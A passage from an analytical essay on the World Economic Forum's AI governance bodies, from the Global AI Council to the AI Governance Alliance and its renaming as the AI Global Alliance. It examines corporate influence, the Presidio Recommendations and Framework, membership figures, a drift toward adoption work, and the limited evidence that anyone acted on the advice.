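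The alliance seems to have lasted about two years. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why the world must collaborate on tech governance* (January 2023) mentions a "Global Alliance on Artificial Intelligence" of companies, governments and civil society groups, which is probably the same body. The Forum dates its present alliance from June 2023, so it does not count the earlier one as the same organisation. There is no known announcement that the earlier alliance had closed.

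### What membership involved

People joined the Council by invitation. Greenman received his invitation after his consultancy, Best Practice AI, had worked on the centre's toolkit for company boards, according to SalesTech Star's *Best Practice AI Is First UK AI Firm*. The alliance's members were organisations, and its launch documents do not explain how the Forum admitted them or who picked the steering committee.

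The centre organised the Council and used outside money for the economic futures work. The alliance depended more openly on a donor, whose president was one of the alliance's two leaders.

Council members agreed to advise and to share what they knew. Alliance members took on more, since they were supposed to "identify and implement" good tools, but the Forum did not ask them to adopt a particular tool, meet a target or publish their progress. Neither body's launch documents mention any penalty for inactive members. Membership could still be useful from the first day. Greenman's firm publicised his seat and described itself as the first British AI company to join the centre's AI programme.

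### The dispute over company influence

The leaders of Microsoft and IBM, which sell AI, co-chaired bodies meant to shape how governments and companies control it. Voters had not chosen either man and could not remove him. In autumn 2020, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, had argued for a global alliance to take back power from large technology companies and defend democracy. She was not writing about the Forum, but VentureBeat mentioned her argument when it covered the launch of the Forum's alliance, which the leader of one of those companies co-chaired.

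Dhar defended the Forum's approach to VentureBeat, saying that he preferred shared decisions to "corralling the behavior of tech companies" and that the alliance would change the balance of power by bringing the elite and the marginalised together. He spoke as "a representative of civil society", though he headed a billion-dollar foundation that was funding the alliance.

Krishna's remarks at the launch give the critics some support. He said governments should regulate AI according to its risk and not "with a blunt hammer", which would stop innovation. IBM had been promoting much the same policy, under the name "precision regulation", since the Davos meeting a year earlier. The position is respectable, but Krishna was now presenting his company's policy as co-chair of a body that claimed to serve the public. Firth-Butterfield moderated, according to the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Foundation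 joins global leaders at Davos to shape future of AI leadership* (2021).

Defenders can point out that ministers, a union leader, UN agencies and non-profits were also members of one body or the other. The Forum was also not taking over work that a treaty body was already doing. The OECD's principles were not binding, and Swissinfo's *Can WEF break the impasse on global governance of AI?* noted that there were still no global rules in January 2024. By then the UN had set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI, but it too could only advise.

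The membership was therefore broader than the critics' case suggests, but this mattered only to the extent that members had influence. The launch documents do not explain how members would settle a disagreement, so it is impossible to tell whether Burrow, for example, could have blocked something IBM wanted. The absence of a treaty body was a good reason to hold the discussions, but it did not give the Forum's invitees any authority to speak for the public.

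The economic futures study is the best evidence against the charge that companies used these bodies to write rules in their own favour. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, co-chaired the Council, yet the study's proposals included tougher antitrust policy, taxes on automation, stronger unions and more workers on company boards, which few technology companies would have asked for. But the study wasn't binding, so the companies lost nothing by it. They also gained a prominent place in the discussion, which Microsoft has kept. Smith is on the steering committee of the AI Global Alliance, alongside executives from Google and OpenAI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Our Partners*.

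## The AI Governance Alliance and its change into the AI Global Alliance

### The San Francisco summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Five months later, from 26 to 28 April 2023, the Forum held a summit on generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) at the centre, in partnership with the non-profit AI Commons. According to the World Economic Forum's *Breaking Down Barriers* (2023), the co-chairs were Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela of LinkedIn and Amir Banifatemi of AI Commons.

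More than 100 people took part in the summit. Forum staff wrote up the results as *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI*, a list of 30 recommendations that the Forum published on 14 June 2023. Six of the eight people on the summit's steering committee worked for technology companies, three of them for Meta. The other two were the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania.

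Sixteen of the recommendations are about how developers build and release models, five about openness and international cooperation, and nine about the effects on society. Some ask for very little, such as the one that everyone should use precise terms. Others would cost developers or governments real money or freedom:

- Developers should use "red teams", people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, from the design stage until release. The teams should include people of different genders and backgrounds.
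- Companies should document where AI-generated content comes from, so that users can tell it from human work. They should also let people know when they are dealing with a machine.
- Governments and businesses should review AI models step by step, before and after release, much as regulators check new drugs and cars. An independent auditor or an international agency should oversee the reviews, and governments could add certification or licensing.
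- Developers and researchers should share source code, models, datasets and tests in an open registry.
- Governments should update copyright law, build up their own AI expertise and consider creating a global AI governance initiative.

The review process would change the industry most, because a developer might have to wait for outside approval before releasing a product. But the Forum did not specify which models would need a review, who would choose the auditor or what would happen to a model that failed. The participants had to reach consensus, and it is much easier to agree on "an independent auditor or international agency" than on a named body with defined powers.

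Some of the recommendations also conflict. Developers are supposed to share models openly and release them "without compromising safety", but they may be unable to do both if a model could help someone do serious harm.

### The launch of the alliance

The World Economic Forum (2023) launched the AI Governance Alliance on 15 June, the day after it published the recommendations. In *We must come together to ensure an AI future*, Li and Jurgens acknowledged that the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and others were already working on principles for AI. They argued that these efforts were promising but not enough, because the technology was moving so fast that governments and companies had to work on it together.

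The alliance started with three workstreams. The first, on safe systems and technologies, would develop shared terms, benchmarks and ways to trace how a model was made. The second, on applications and transformation, would help business and government leaders use generative AI responsibly. The third, on resilient governance and regulation, would work with policymakers on ethical frameworks and "regulatory measures specific to generative AI".

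The launch announcement included endorsements from Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM, all of which develop AI models. It quoted no government, university or civil society group.

The Forum described the new alliance as an expansion of "the existing framework" but did not explain what that framework was. Neither the announcement nor Li and Jurgens's article mentions the Global AI Council or the Global AI Action Alliance, so there is no record of the new body taking over their projects or members. Some of the same companies stayed involved, however. Microsoft's Brad Smith joined the new steering committee, and IBM became a knowledge partner.

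The World Economic Forum says the steering committee advises on the alliance's reports and reviews them. The committee had ten members when the United Arab Emirates' AI minister, Omar Al Olama, joined, according to Emirates 24/7's *World Economic Forum selects Omar Al Olama for Steering Committee*. Its current members include ministers from Rwanda and Singapore, the chair of the consultancy Bain, a cybersecurity professor at Oxford, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, and a senior executive of the chipmaker Qualcomm. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also have seats, so executives of AI developers help review the advice the alliance gives them.

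In November 2023, more than 200 people attended a second summit in San Francisco. Participants called for an international governance framework and for poorer countries to have better access to data and computing power, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Leaders Advance Responsible AI Development at Governance Summit* (2023). They also debated open release, on which the Presidio Recommendations had given mixed advice, and concluded that it needed clear definitions and careful thought about its benefits and drawbacks.

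### What the knowledge partners did

IBM and Accenture, which both sell advice on using AI, were the alliance's knowledge partners. The Technical University of Munich describes the alliance as "led together with" the two companies. Their role was more than nominal, but this description probably overstates it, since Li ran the alliance for the Forum.

The clearest example is the safety paper of January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024), produced with IBM Consulting. It credits three Forum employees and seven project fellows, all seven from IBM. Its first reference, on the risks of generative AI, is a paper by IBM's ethics board. About 60 working group members commented on the drafts. They came from companies such as Google, Meta, Huawei and Tencent, universities, and non-profits including the Future of Life Institute, but none came from a ministry or regulator.

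IBM's engineers knew the subject, and comments from rivals and academics reduced the risk that the paper would simply promote IBM's products. But the fellows who worked on the safety paper, unlike those who worked on the purchasing guidelines, included no government official who could take the draft back to their government.

### The three papers of January 2024

The alliance released its first three papers at Davos on 18 January 2024, one from each workstream. The *Presidio AI Framework* deals with foundation models, large general-purpose models that other companies adapt for their own products. It covers a model's life cycle and assigns responsibility to four groups: the creators who build the model, the adapters who tailor it to a task, the people who use it directly, and the people who use it through an application.

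The model's life cycle starts with data collection. The creator then builds and releases the model. People then use it directly, as with a chatbot, or an adapter adjusts it and puts it into an application. The Forum places safeguards at three points in this cycle and gives two examples for each.

| Phase | Who is responsible | Safeguards | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Creator | Red teaming; training the model on people's ratings of its answers | Red teams may miss unknown risks; the ratings can introduce new biases |
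| Release | Creator | Documentation of the model and its data; restrictions on use | Creators must balance openness against trade secrets; licences lack common standards |
| Adaptation | Adapter | Checking whether performance changes over time; watermarking | People can remove a watermark or paraphrase the text |

Release therefore comes between building and use, and it matters most when there is no adapter, because someone who types a question directly into a chatbot depends entirely on what the creator did in the first two phases.

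The Forum's main advice is to "shift left", a term from software engineering. Diagrams of a product's life run from left to right, so shifting left means dealing with a problem earlier. The Forum advises creators to move some safeguards from release to building and others from use to release, and adapters to add theirs before the model goes into an application. The paper gives the example of a person who asks a company to delete their data from a model. The creator may have to retrain the model, which is expensive, and an adapter may struggle to stop the data from appearing in answers. Dealing with the data at the start would have been cheaper.

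How much a creator can do later depends on how it releases the model. The paper describes five levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. If the creator hosts the model, it can block sensitive requests and track use. Once people can download the model, they can study and improve it, but they may also bypass its safeguards, and the creator can hardly monitor them. Early safeguards therefore matter most for open models. The Forum listed the advantages and drawbacks of each level without recommending one, which kept the paper acceptable to companies with open models and to those with closed ones.

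The framework clearly sets out who can do what, and when. It does not specify a test result that should stop a release, and it leaves government regulation to the third paper. The Forum promised a longer list of safeguards and a checklist for applying the framework. The alliance's published timeline includes nothing under either description, although a later playbook may contain some of this material.

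The other two papers are broader. *Unlocking Value from Generative AI* is for organisations that want to adopt the technology. According to the World Economic Forum (2024), it advises them to judge each proposed use separately, involve different groups in oversight, communicate openly and prepare their staff for the change. *Generative AI Governance* compares national approaches and calls for international coordination and common standards to avoid incompatible rules. Introducing the series, Li (2024) also called for partners to help close the digital divide between countries.

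The governance workstream followed this up in October 2024 with *Governance in the Age of Generative AI*. Li told The Innovator that more than 110 people from 27 countries had worked on the paper, which drew on over 700 written comments. Several chapters examine whether existing laws, such as the European Union's rules on privacy and digital markets, can be reconciled with generative AI. Li said that industry worried most about liability, the cost of complying with different countries' rules, and intellectual property, which had been among the most contentious issues.

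### Membership and the change of name

In the same interview, Li said the alliance had more than 390 member organisations, including OpenAI, Cohere and Databricks, and that the Forum had invited over 30 governments. Companies had to belong to the Forum before they could join the alliance. Li recommended the alliance to officials as "a shortcut" to knowledge that would otherwise take them six to twelve months to get.

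The later membership figures are hard to reconcile. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), whose information the Forum dates to 30 June 2025, lists 644 members from 500 organisations. The Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance*, which includes a timeline that runs to June 2026, lists 603 members from more than 500 organisations. The alliance's home page, *AI Global Alliance*, reports more than 1,200 individual members and 600 organisations.

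The Forum probably updated the timeline and left an old count of 603 beside it, though membership may instead have fallen and then doubled. The number of organisations is a better guide. It rose from about 390 in autumn 2024 to 500 by mid-2025, and perhaps to 600 since.

The World Economic Forum still used the name "AI Governance Alliance" in its annual report of 5 September 2025, but had changed it to "AI Global Alliance" by the report of 1 September 2026. By then the alliance belonged to the new Centre for AI Excellence. The abbreviation AIGA fits both names, so documents that use only the abbreviation do not help to narrow the date of the change.

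The Forum's timeline now begins with "Launch of the AI Global Alliance" in June 2023, though the body was called the AI Governance Alliance at the time. Organisations normally use their current names when telling their history, but here the change is important because readers of the timeline would not learn that the Forum founded the alliance with "governance" in its title.

### From governance to adoption

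The timeline has 15 entries for publications between January 2024 and June 2026, counting each series once. The first is the set of three papers from January 2024, which covered safety, adoption and governance equally. The table sorts the other 14 by their titles. Three of them are about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

| Subject | Publications |
|---|---|
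| Governance, responsible AI and AI agents | *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (October 2024); *Navigating the AI Frontier* (December 2024); *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (September 2025); *AI Agents in Action: Foundations for Evaluation and Governance* (November 2025); *AI Agents in Action: A Playbook for Trusted Adoption, Authorization and Scaling* (May 2026) |
| Business transformation | *Industries in the Intelligent Age* (January 2025); *Proof over Promise* (January 2026); *Organizational Transformation in the Age of AI* (March 2026); *Asia's Human-led AI Opportunity* (June 2026); *The AI-First Operating System* (June 2026) |
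| National competitiveness, infrastructure and energy | *Blueprint for Intelligent Economies* (January 2025); *From Paradox to Progress* (December 2025); *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* (January 2026); *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (May 2026) |

Governance and business transformation have five entries each over the whole period, but the share of entries about governance or agents fell over time. Both of the later 2024 reports were on those subjects, compared with two of the five entries in 2025 and one of the seven in the first half of 2026, a playbook whose title puts "adoption" before "authorization". The count understates the business side, since *Industries in the Intelligent Age* is a series of nine reports, according to Digitalisation World's *Advancing AI transformation*.

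The papers' titles are only a rough guide to their subjects. The paper on AI infrastructure, for example, is partly about governance, because it includes a framework for "digital embassies", which let a country keep data abroad under its own law. The Forum has also published on AI since June. In a September 2026 report, it called for lasting partnerships between governments and technology companies on security, according to Open Magazine's *AI and Geopolitical Conflicts Are Rewriting Global Security Rules, Warns WEF* (2026). That report is closer to governance than to adoption, but nothing connects it specifically to the alliance.

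The alliance's structure changed in the same direction. Only two of its seven current tracks, on governance and on frontier AI systems, continue the two workstreams on safety and regulation. Four others cover industries, national competitiveness, energy and "AI-first" companies, and the last is MINDS, a programme that recognises successful uses of AI. The World Economic Forum's *Centre for AI Excellence* page lists innovation and adoption as the centre's first pillar and governance as its third.

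Li has defended the combination since at least 2024. "Even though the name is AI Governance Alliance, it's not just about governance," she told The Innovator. She called governance a goal, but said people first had to understand the technology and how industries were using it. Many organisations had already adopted generative AI, and employees were using consumer products at work whether or not their employers had rules for them. On this view, an adoption guide that includes safeguards will reach companies that would never read a paper on regulation. The January 2026 report on successful AI projects fits this argument, as the companies in it had supported their projects with responsible governance, according to LatestLY.

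AI adoption was part of the Alliance's work from the beginning. One of the three original workstreams was about using AI, and the launch announcement included a promise to "maximize the economic and social value" of the technology. The governance work has also continued. According to the World Economic Forum's *Initiatives* page, the governance track now works on turning principles into practice, and the frontier track works on governance practices for AI agents.

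The Forum's own descriptions of the alliance suggest that its aim changed before its name did. In June 2023, the Forum described it as an initiative "focused on responsible generative artificial intelligence". By the annual report of September 2025, when the alliance still had its old name, its purpose was the "responsible and effective adoption of AI" to transform industries and make countries more competitive. The report listed better governance third among the benefits.

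I find this case stronger. Companies do need help with both, and a good adoption guide can prevent harm. But a company that deploys AI carefully is looking after its own operations, while the Presidio Recommendations also called for outside reviewers, licences and a global initiative, which would constrain companies whether or not they agreed. The newer work proposes much less of this, although the need for it remained. Li (2025) wrote at the end of the year, in *From experimentation to infrastructure*, that governance was maturing more slowly than adoption, and in the next six months the alliance published mostly on adoption.

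The alliance's membership may explain part of the change. Most of the Forum's partners are not AI developers, and a bank or a carmaker has more use for advice on deploying AI than for a paper on licensing foundation models. Consultancies such as Accenture also earn money by helping companies adopt AI.

### Whether anyone acted on the advice

Cathy Li told an Australian audience in December 2023 that "declarations, while necessary, are not sufficient" and that the real work was the action that followed (*Cathy Li's address to the AI Leadership Summit*, 2023). She said the alliance would help decision-makers put better forms of AI governance in place, but there is little evidence that it has.

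The closest thing to a government response to the alliance's recommendations came from the United Arab Emirates, which signed a memorandum of understanding with the Forum at Davos in January 2025. According to the Forum, this led to an initiative on regulatory innovation, but that was another Forum initiative, and there is no sign that the country changed a rule because of the recommendations. Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, said in January 2024 that her country had joined the alliance so that it would not have to catch up with others on AI governance. She also announced a summit at which African countries would work towards a common AI strategy. Her remarks show that the alliance was useful to her government as a place to be heard, but they don't show that the government adopted its advice.

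Any influence on developers is even harder to trace, because they may follow the alliance's advice without having read it. Companies do use red teams and publish documentation about their models, but both practices are older than the alliance, and the *Presidio AI Framework* itself says that some organisations were already moving safeguards to earlier phases.

The Forum's own reports are the most likely place to find the alliance's successes, because the Forum has good reason to publicise them. The 2025 annual report credits the Forum's trade alliance with saving traders more than $213 million. For the AI alliance, it gives the number of members, the industries consulted and the reports and frameworks produced, but it does not name a government or developer that adopted any of them. The technology chapter in the Forum's account of its work for 2025–2026 covers converging technologies, cyber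 resilience and the affiliate centres, but reports no results from the AI alliance. The Presidio Recommendations proposed a licensing system for AI models and an open registry, both of which would be easy to recognise if adopted, but no government or company is known to have created either in response.
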